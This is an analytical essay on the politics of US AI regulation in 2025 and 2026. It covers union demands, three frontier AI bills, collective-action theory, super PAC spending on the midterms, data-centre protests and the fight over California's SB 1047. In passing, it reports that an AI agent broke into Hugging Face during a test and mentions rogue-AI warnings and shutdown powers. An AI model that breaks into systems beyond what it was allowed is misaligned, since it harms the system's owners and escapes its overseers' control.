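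Consultation records offer a rough check on such a list. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultations on AI. Every type of respondent supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI and wanted laxer rules than NGOs, research institutes and other non-business groups. The difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, where businesses presumably had more to lose. The data exclude groups that did not respond, and they date from before ChatGPT made AI widely debated.

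### What unions have asked for

The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of American unions, with 63 member unions and nearly 15 million workers. Its AI principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), call for workers to have a say in how companies develop and introduce the technology, for bargaining over its use, and for enforcement that makes employers "think twice". *AFL-CIO Develops Worker-Centric Approach to AI*, in ADMIN Magazine, lists eight principles, the first of which is stronger labour rights and more opportunity for collective bargaining. The federation also has a task force that presses for state and local AI safety policy, according to an AFL-CIO press release.

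In a joint statement on the website of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and other unions ask Congress to set minimum protections that states may exceed. They argue that a fixed national framework would soon become outdated. They also have a practical reason. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Semafor in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake* that state legislatures are "really where the game is" because little is happening in Washington.

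In early September 2026, California's unions urged the governor to sign nine bills on AI at work. One aim was to stop software from firing or disciplining people, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*. Nicolle Pillion, a hospital call handler, described software that monitored her calls and gave her repeated feedback that she lacked empathy. Canadian unions want stronger AI laws, independent oversight, protection from surveillance and discrimination, and a larger role for themselves, according to the Canadian Labour Congress' *Statement from CLC President, Bea Bruske, on the Federal Government's AI strategy* (2026).

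Most of these demands concern employers, but frontier safety rules apply to developers, so a hospital could keep using Pillion's software under any of the main federal proposals for frontier models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for licensing AI companies comes closer to what unions want, since it would put a union representative on each company's board and require the company to bargain with its workers. The plan is still a framework, not a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Unions will therefore probably fight harder against preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, than for the testing of frontier models.

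The American Federation of Teachers is a partial exception, because its president, Randi Weingarten, has warned of a danger that teachers face no more than anyone else does. According to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, she called for AI safety rules and said that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction".

Unions also disagree with one another, depending on the kind of work their members do. National Nurses United, the university professors' association and the flight attendants' union support a bill to pause the building of data centres. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers opposes any ban and gives its members suggested text for social media posts about "good-paying union jobs". *Labor unions nationwide are navigating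 the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) notes that building workers were already gaining from the construction boom. After a debate at its convention, the AFL-CIO decided to support data centres that pay their share of costs, use water and power carefully and employ union labour, and Shuler rejected a moratorium.

### Who would bear the duties in three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act in November. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, had proposed the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, each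 of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The last two columns below are inferred from the duties in each proposal, because the sponsors speak mostly of protecting the public.

| Duty or power | Proposal | Who would bear it | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment by independent organisations | FRONTIER, MONITOR | The largest developers | The public; organisations that sell assessments |
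| Testing by government evaluators inside the company | SAFE AI | Frontier developers; taxpayers, if they fund the evaluators | The public; customers who cannot test models themselves |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Frontier developers; customers awaiting new models | The public; rivals whose models already have approval |
| Binding federal safety standards | SAFE AI | Frontier developers | The public; developers that already meet the standards |
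| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI | Frontier developers and their investors | People and companies that the model harms |
| Limits on growth in capability, if the regulator sets them | SAFE AI | The fastest-moving developers; investors; chip makers | The public; slower rivals |
| Government power to block a dangerous model | All three | The model's developer and users | The public |
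| Survival of stronger state laws | All three | Developers that must follow several sets of rules | Residents of those states; groups that won the laws |

Almost every duty falls on the same few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other firms' AI. Most businesses in the country therefore have little reason to fight over the Act, unless they expect to pay more for AI.

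Small changes to the text alter which companies bear the burden. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, continuous independent assessment applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Kasanmascheff reports that the November outline lowered the spending threshold to $5 billion. The July bill would also have stopped states from adding obligations on audits, incident reports and openness about risk, a benefit to developers that unions had been working to deny them. The revised outline instead keeps state laws that are more protective.

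The choice of evaluator also determines who profits. Andrew Freedman endorsed the FRONTIER Act in a statement that Capitol Releases collected. He heads Fathom, an organisation that favours a competitive market of independent verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, with only about five laboratories to assess. Private assessors would lose their market if Congress took that advice, so they could support regulation in general without supporting the SAFE AI Act.

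The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act may have made it easier to oppose by delaying most of its measures for 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once. During that time, developers could seek changes while the public would see few of the benefits.

### Olson's condition for acting alone

A list of stakes does not reveal who will act on them. Mancur Olson, an American economist, showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often do nothing about it. If a campaign wins a law, everyone in the group enjoys the result whether they paid for the campaign or not. Each member would therefore like the others to pay. Someone will act alone only if that person's own share of the benefit is worth more than the whole cost:

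F × V > C

V is the value of success to the whole group, F is one member's fraction of that value, and C is the cost of the campaign. As an invented example, suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and benefit 250 million adults by $8 each. A campaign to defeat or pass the rule costs $50 million and is certain to work if the other side doesn't campaign.

| | Firms | Adults |
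|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 250 million |
| Stake of each | $200 million | $8 |
| Stake of the whole group | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Equal share of a campaign | $10 million | 20 cents |
| Would one member pay for it all? | Yes | No |

The rule would leave society $1 billion better off, and the public has twice as much at stake as the firms. Any one firm would still pay $50 million to save $200 million, but each adult would gain only $8, which is too little for anyone to pay that sum alone. The public could win if each adult paid 20 cents, but somebody would have to collect it from 250 million people, each of whom would get the $8 whether or not they paid.

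The firms have a milder version of the same problem, because each would prefer another to pay. If they could not talk, and each chose at random with odds that made paying and waiting equally attractive, each would pay about 29 per cent of the time. About 18 per cent of the time, all five would wait and the rule would pass. A trade association that charges each firm $10 million prevents them from all waiting.

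Real campaigns often fail. A firm would pay for this one alone if the chance of changing the outcome exceeded 25 per cent, and five firms sharing the bill would pay if the chance exceeded 5 per cent. A single adult would not pay for the campaign even if it were certain to succeed.

Framing AI risk as a common danger raises each person's stake but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the rule also reduced each adult's chance of dying in a catastrophe, and each valued the reduction at $100,000. The public's total stake would be about $25 trillion, but one person would still have to spend $50 million to gain $100,000. People may care more about the issue and tell pollsters so, but by Olson's reasoning they have no more reason than before to pay for a campaign.

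Olson thought that large groups organised mainly when they could offer members selective incentives, meaning benefits that outsiders did not get, such as insurance or a professional journal. He also expected the member with the largest stake to pay more than its fair share of the cost, while smaller members benefited without contributing their full share. In AI, the biggest developers would then pay for most of the industry's lobbying.

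### Wilson's four kinds of politics

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, applied similar reasoning to both the costs and the benefits of a policy. Each can be concentrated, falling heavily on a few, or diffuse, falling lightly on many. The possible combinations make four kinds of politics.

Wilson used the term "client politics" for cases where a few people gain and many each lose a little. The beneficiaries organise and hardly anyone resists. Preemption can work this way, since a handful of developers escape state rules and residents of many states each lose a little protection. When both the gains and the losses are concentrated, both sides organise and fight, which Wilson called "interest-group politics". Collective licences that make developers pay artists would be an example.

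In majoritarian politics, both the costs and the benefits of a policy are spread widely. Senator Ron Wyden's bill to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent would be an example if general taxes paid for it. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes it among several bills for displaced workers. Others would tax AI companies, which would concentrate the costs and give those companies a strong reason to lobby.

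Mandatory testing of frontier models puts the costs on a few developers and spreads the benefits across the public. By Olson's reasoning, laws like this should fail, but they sometimes pass, as American car-safety and pollution laws did in the 1960s and 1970s. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because someone has to speak for the people who will not organise.

Single provisions are easier to classify than whole bills. The SAFE AI Act's liability provisions might set developers against companies their models had hacked, which would be interest-group politics, while its testing provisions would remain entrepreneurial politics. Wilson's categories also depend on perceived costs and benefits. If developers persuade small businesses that a testing rule will raise the price of their software, a cost concentrated on developers begins to look diffuse.

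### What upsets the prediction

In the example, a donor with $10 billion could fund the public's campaign with 0.5 per cent of their wealth, but would gain only $8 from the rule and so would need another reason to care about the result. Two and a half million adults could also fund it by giving $20 each, again at a loss. Recruiting one wealthy person is much easier, so whether a diffuse interest organises may depend on what a few rich people believe.

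A policy entrepreneur is someone who puts time and reputation into getting a proposal adopted. Legislators can do this at public expense, and accidents give them an opportunity. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would apparently not have covered that breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. The breach still drew attention to shutdown powers in general, and a policy entrepreneur can use such attention to promote a bill even if it would not have covered the accident.

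Existing organisations have already covered the start-up costs that stop new ones from forming. A union has members, staff and a way of collecting money, all built for other purposes. Shuler said the AFL-CIO would use its local labour councils across the country to direct members to their state legislatures over AI. The marginal cost of such a campaign is far below $50 million, so unions could represent interests well beyond those of their members. But their leaders must first keep their members united, which probably explains why the federation's position on data centres tries to satisfy both the electricians and the nurses.

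Some people act because they think it is right. In San Francisco, a small group rallied outside a hospital to demand a halt to AI, though none of them could have expected to change the outcome. Olson's condition wrongly predicts that nobody would come, but the small turnout suggests that the prediction is not far off. Moral motives matter most where a little money or effort has a large effect, as in research or in testimony on a bill that few others follow.

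The example also assumes that every firm wants to defeat the rule. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump made the same assumption in September, when he asked who had ever seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler offers a partial answer in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argues that industries often seek regulation and generally get rules that serve them, for instance by keeping out newcomers or holding back substitutes. He found that American states set looser weight limits on lorries where farmers owned many of them and where railways had less to fear from road competition. A company may therefore welcome a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises a rival's costs more.

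In autumn 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal AI safety bill with members of Congress. The framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those thresholds burden Anthropic and spare small competitors, so they favour newcomers rather than keep them out.

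Other parts of the draft would benefit Anthropic. It would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of great harm. That protection could matter to Anthropic, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the version that interferes with it least. On 30 November Amodei proposed stricter measures, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI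 Slowdown* (2026).

A rule can also protect large companies unintentionally. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's critique of the July FRONTIER Act, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could leave new developers waiting until their money ran out. The July version required licensed assessors only for developers with billions of dollars in revenue and spending, so a shortage would have delayed the incumbents first. The lower threshold in the November outline makes the warning somewhat more plausible, because a fast-growing challenger would reach it sooner and wait behind companies that already had an assessor.

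## Checking the prediction against lobbying, election money and local protest

If the reasoning about stakes is sound, a few companies should have done most of the work to shape AI policy in 2025 and 2026, and the general public very little. Companies and their investors did provide most of the money, but they spent much of it opposing one another. The public mostly stayed out of the argument over safety rules, but people in many towns organised against data centres.

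### Comments and hearings

US federal agencies must generally invite written comments on planned rules, and anyone may send one. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They set aside 10,452 that were too short to contain much of substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of those, so individuals sent at least 61 per cent of all the comments. Of the 2,664 comments the researchers kept, 709 (27 per cent) came from businesses, the largest group.

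So the public did take part, but mostly in a form that has little influence. The researchers also removed mass-comment campaigns, which earlier work had found to have little measurable influence on final rules. In a survey they cite, former Environmental Protection Agency officials valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Members of the public who write a paragraph about their worries usually include neither.

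Comments to the agencies from universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society organisations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. Citations are an imperfect measure of that control, because a developer describing its own unreleased system has nothing to cite but may still tell an official more than anyone else could. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which suggests that firms leave formal arguments to the associations they jointly fund.

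Industry was more prominent in Congress's early hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024 and counted ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. The paper elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21, so industry's share is uncertain. The heads of Condé Nast and two trade associations testified for the news business, which AI threatens to disrupt. But senators choose their witnesses, so the list reflects whom they wanted to hear as well as who had organised.

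Leach argues that senators took up the industry's claims, including the claim that nobody can stop AI. One of the examples doesn't show this very well, because Senator Cory Booker used the image of the AI genie being out of the bottle at the first hearing, before an Nvidia executive used it at the third.

### Two networks of campaign money

The industry's most visible effort was in the midterm elections of November 2026, through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigning but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants a light federal framework in place of state laws. Public First, which began some months later to oppose it, favours stricter rules. Each network has a committee for Democrats, another for Republicans and an allied nonprofit that need not name its donors, according to Citation Needed's campaign-finance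 tracker.

Very few donors paid for Leading the Future. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) puts its contributions at $125.79 million by 29 October, while a federal summary described in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) gives $75.98 million by 14 October. Truthdig may have counted the same money twice, because the totals differ by close to $50 million and it lists $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and another $50 million from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On either figure, the firm, its founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave about 99 per cent. Other companies would also benefit from lighter rules but gave little. The AI search company Perplexity, for example, gave $100,000, according to HR NEWS (2026). This fits Olson's expectation that the small members of a group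 will leave the large ones to pay for most of what benefits them all.

The other side depended heavily on a single developer. Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for the Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, so its $40 million does not belong in a total of campaign spending. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a large gift for other work frees other donors' money for campaigning. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million personally.

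Anthropic explained its first gift by saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safety efforts. According to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Whichever account is closer to the truth, a company provided much of the money for a cause whose benefits would be spread across the public.

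| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; the Brockmans | Anthropic, through the nonprofit |
| Reported total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These totals and results come from a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit carried just after the vote, and the $63 million is Public First's own figure. Federal records up to late October suggest the networks spent less. According to Sledge's analysis, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. HR NEWS reports that, in the same analysis, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. The total is $59.2 million, about half of the $117 million the networks reportedly spent.

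Late advertising, state races and issue campaigns that name no candidate could explain some of the gap. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which would leave about $23 million for Public First, so the larger gap is probably on Public First's side. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, and adding it to their spending would count the money twice. Committees were still filing post-election reports in early December, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), so both totals are provisional.

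### Win rates and safe seats

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's won 59 per cent, though two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when Bloomberg counted. These rates are very weak evidence of which network was more effective, because the two networks chose different kinds of race.

A super PAC can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing candidates.

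The same arithmetic could account for the whole difference between the AI networks. In this invented split, they do equally well in competitive races.

| | Competitive races won | Safe races won | All races won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 9 of 16 | 32 of 32 | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | 9 of 16 | 1 of 1 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record in close contests was probably worse than this. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, and most of its money went to expected winners, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. When it announced $2 million for Senate primaries in May, it was backing front-runners in solidly Republican Louisiana and Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026).

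Money spent in a safe seat can still affect who takes office, because the primary may be the only real contest. In March, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in Texas and North Carolina. All three won their primaries and were then almost certain to enter Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary after the network spent $877,000 on advertisements for the winner. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times in *'I got crushed'* (2026), but his 30-point loss was probably too large for advertising alone to explain.

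The national swing to the Democrats also matters, because voters angry about prices could defeat a candidate regardless of a super PAC's position on AI. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. Public First had lost only one race by early July, according to CNBC figures republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), but several of the Republicans it supported lost in November. Leading the Future's network and an allied committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the account, on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Elon Musk gave $486 million to Republican causes, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won.

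Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. One praised Representative Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies, and another quoted Trump's praise of Representative Celeste Maloy. The success of such advertisements is not evidence of voters' views on safety rules.

### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where they spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator. That was 42 per cent of their spending on primaries. Leading the Future made Bores its first target. He had co-sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

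Bores lost in June, by about 39 per cent to 35 with most of the votes counted. With a four-point margin in a crowded field, nobody can tell whether the industry's money defeated him, though this is the race where it most appears to have worked. The AI money on his side came to $13.2 million or more, compared with about $8.2 million on the other side. The winner, Micah Lasher, also had the support of the governor, the retiring member and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, as well as $10 million from a super PAC that Bloomberg backed. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run against the industry.

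Bores's defeat may not have helped the industry. Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores did not, according to an article reposted by Encode AI. The developers' investors therefore removed the sponsor of a disclosure law but got a legislator who might obstruct the developers' building plans. The result also did not show that supporting strict AI laws ends a career, a conclusion that Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) had warned against. Two legislators who wrote major state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

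Leading the Future won, but it also lost support from two donors. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the donors, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. A list of groups that treats OpenAI as one interest would leave out the employees, who had no vote on their president's donations but could embarrass him.

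Only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Observers told Sledge this was because the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said that money has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. The second explanation fits Public First better, since it also spent little in the general election despite campaigning for the more popular position. But its super PACs may have run short of money, as the Citation Needed tracker showed them with nothing left in July.

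### Voters' opinions at the polls

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good. About six in ten said the same in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 voters. Only a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

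After the election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported a higher figure, with more than half of voters calling AI data centres a major factor. The Daily Caller News Foundation gives 56 per cent for AI and data centres, but that combines the answers "crucial" and "major". In a poll that asks about each issue separately, people can call all of them major, so the figure measures how many voters cared about AI, not how many switched candidates because of it.

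*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both campaigned on the subject and beat Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Democrats made large gains that year, so these wins are weak evidence that the issue helped. The CBS poll provides better evidence, because most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For these voters, at least, a strong opinion about data centres did not outweigh party.

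### Local opposition to data centres

Protesters have had much clearer effects on construction. In the first quarter of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centres worth about $130 billion, according to the tracking project Data Center Watch, cited by Inc. Russia (2026). That was nearly as many projects as in the whole of 2025, though the count includes delays that may last only months. In polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of American adults who opposed a new data centre nearby rose from 49 per cent in the spring to 61 per cent by August.

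In response, New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres in July. It will last a year and covers data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The governor of Texas also responded, ordering a review of data centres' applications to connect to the power grid, and the grid operator then suspended a key stage of the process.

In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to Bloomberg. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, probably using a different definition. Opponents of data centres won everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota. The results don't represent the whole country, because such questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

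Most Americans dislike the idea of a data centre nearby, and most also worry about AI in general, but only the dislike of data centres has produced a movement, with meetings, petitions and votes in hundreds of neighbourhoods. The difference is that a data centre affects a specific group of people who live near it. Suppose 200 households near a site each expect to lose $10,000, and a lawyer and some leaflets cost $20,000. No household would gain by paying the whole bill, but an equal share is only $100. Neighbours can also see who has contributed, while the strangers who would have to fund a national campaign for safety testing cannot.

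The site is also visible, and opponents usually hear about it before construction starts. A council or planning board must vote on a known date, and a few dozen angry people can fill the room, as they did in Kingston and Delhi. By contrast, no town meeting decides whether a company may release a new model. A resident who fears that model has no obvious official to persuade and may not learn of the release until it has happened.

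Harm concentrated near the sites does not explain all the opposition to data centres. The CBS exit poll found majorities against new ones in urban, suburban and rural areas, and most of those voters presumably live nowhere near a proposed site. Some may be worried about their electricity bills. Birnbaum and Allison report in *Data centres to deepfakes* that bills have risen by as much as 267 per cent and that voters increasingly blame AI. Others may object to AI itself. In the CBS poll, people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

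Zoning hearings may therefore give people a way to act on a general worry for which there is no hearing. The campaign-finance researcher Rick Claypool told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout", and in the same comment mentioned fears about jobs and even about AI killing everyone. It's also possible that people who already oppose a noisy building nearby become more willing to believe bad things about what goes on inside it. A single exit poll cannot separate these explanations.

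The industry tried to widen the dispute by appealing to people who would gain from construction. Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, spent more than $5 million on advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. One asked viewers to think of data centres as "electricians, engineers, manufacturers", a view the electricians' union already shared. The group also claimed that data centres had created over 95,000 jobs in Ohio. The advertisements did not endorse a candidate in Ohio's Senate race, and Brown's victory there does not show whether they changed minds about data centres.

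### Which predictions held

As predicted, a few rich beneficiaries organised early. A venture capital firm and one couple paid for nearly all of Leading the Future. The prediction that developers would act together did not hold up. Anthropic gave enough to the opposing side to make the election partly a contest between companies, and an analyst who treated all frontier developers as one group would have misread it.

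It is harder to judge whether the public behaved as the theory predicts. In the contest over safety rules, the public mostly sent short comments and answered pollsters, which fits the theory. The data-centre protests contradict a prediction about the public as a whole, but not one about the households around each site. This explanation assumes that the burdens of a data centre fall mainly on those households, which is easy to claim after they have protested, so it needs a test that it could fail. If having a local body to appeal to matters, opponents should find it harder to stop projects that need no local permit. One possible test is the huge complex that OpenAI and its partners plan to build on federal land in Pike County, Ohio, where local officials probably have less control.

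The election results can't show whether the money influenced policy. Donors look for candidates who are likely to win and already agree with them, so their candidates would do well, and vote as the donors wish, even if the donations had no effect. Public First supported Maloy, who has introduced a bill on AI's nuclear risks and co-sponsored the SAFE AI draft. Its support may have strengthened her commitment, or she may simply have agreed with it already. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Public First had also run advertisements for him.

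A better test would follow legislators who narrowly won contested primaries with a network's help, and compare their votes in the new Congress with those of similar members who had no such help. This test would still miss legislators who never proposed a safety bill because they saw what happened to Bores. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents therefore need only 41 senators to stop a bill, and if its sponsors give up before a vote, there will be no roll call to study.

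## Reading the sides in a fought bill and judging whether a redraft settled it

A bill that reaches a governor leaves evidence beyond the roll call, because groups write letters about it, register for or against it, and sometimes change position when its author redrafts it. California's records are unusually full. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

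### Beliefs that hold a coalition together

Olson and Wilson explained political action mainly by what people stand to gain or lose. The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published in 1988, starts from what people believe. It allows for selfish motives but does not assume them.

In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Weible sort beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, such as how far to trust markets or government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole field, such as whether AI is dangerous enough to regulate and whether the states or the federal government should do it. These are also hard to change. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how many days a company should have to report an accident,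 and people give them up more easily.

In this framework, a coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their efforts. Because these deeper beliefs hold it together, members can disagree over details and remain allies. Opponents can also agree on a detail without settling their main disagreement. For example, Sabatier and Weible suggest that people who want to develop the land around Lake Tahoe and people who want to preserve it might both accept limits on building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

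People also filter new information through what they already believe, and they remember defeats better than victories. Sabatier and Weible think this produces a "devil shift", in which each side believes its opponents are more wicked and more powerful than they probably are. This makes compromise harder because people don't want to concede to opponents they consider wicked.

The framework suits established fields best. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent …* warns that a new policy area may have no clearly established coalitions. AI safety was a new subject for most California lobbyists in 2024, so an analyst should not treat a list of supporters as a coalition without some evidence that they worked together.

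### Coding each group's position

For each group, the analyst writes down its position, the date, the version of the bill it was discussing and the reason it gave. The analyst then decides whether the reason concerns the bill's whole approach or a detail, because a redraft can resolve an objection to a detail.

On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter that the benefits of the newly amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked several details, including the state's influence over auditors. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter dated the same day and headed "OPPOSE", which argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with other countries. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says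 California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim was nearly true, so he could offer OpenAI almost nothing in a redraft.

Anthropic also thought that the federal government might be best placed to handle national security, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies therefore disagreed partly about what Congress would do. More than two years later, Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law, so Anthropic's forecast has been more accurate.

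The table below uses letters, the veto message and two official lists of supporters and opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024, 2025) published the lists, one for SB 1047 in June 2024 and one for SB 53 in September 2025.

| Group | SB 1047 | Stated reason | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour after amendments | Benefits probably exceed costs | Supported |
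| OpenAI | Opposed | Washington should regulate frontier models | In neither list |
| Meta | Raised concerns | California would become a worse place to develop AI | In neither list |
| California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) | Opposed | Liability for other people's misuse, among much else | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group | Opposed | The largest developers would become more entrenched | Opposed |
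| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsored | Danger to Californians and national security | In neither list |
| SEIU California, a union | Supported | None in the register | Supported |
| Governor Newsom | Vetoed | A model's size is a poor guide to its risk | Signed |

Meta's entry comes from ThePrint, which reports that Google had also written to Wiener with concerns. "In neither list" should stay as it is. OpenAI's absence from the SB 53 register is not evidence that it had come to accept state regulation.

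Second-hand lists of a bill's supporters and opponents need checking against the groups' own letters. In *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) list OpenAI among the supporters in a table of leading voices on SB 1047, but OpenAI's own letter opposed the bill. The same table gives the bill's author, Scott Wiener, the first name Anthony and lists Nancy Pelosi, a member of the House, as a senator. They also write that amendments removed the duty on cloud companies to check their customers, but Anthropic was still complaining about that duty after the August amendments.

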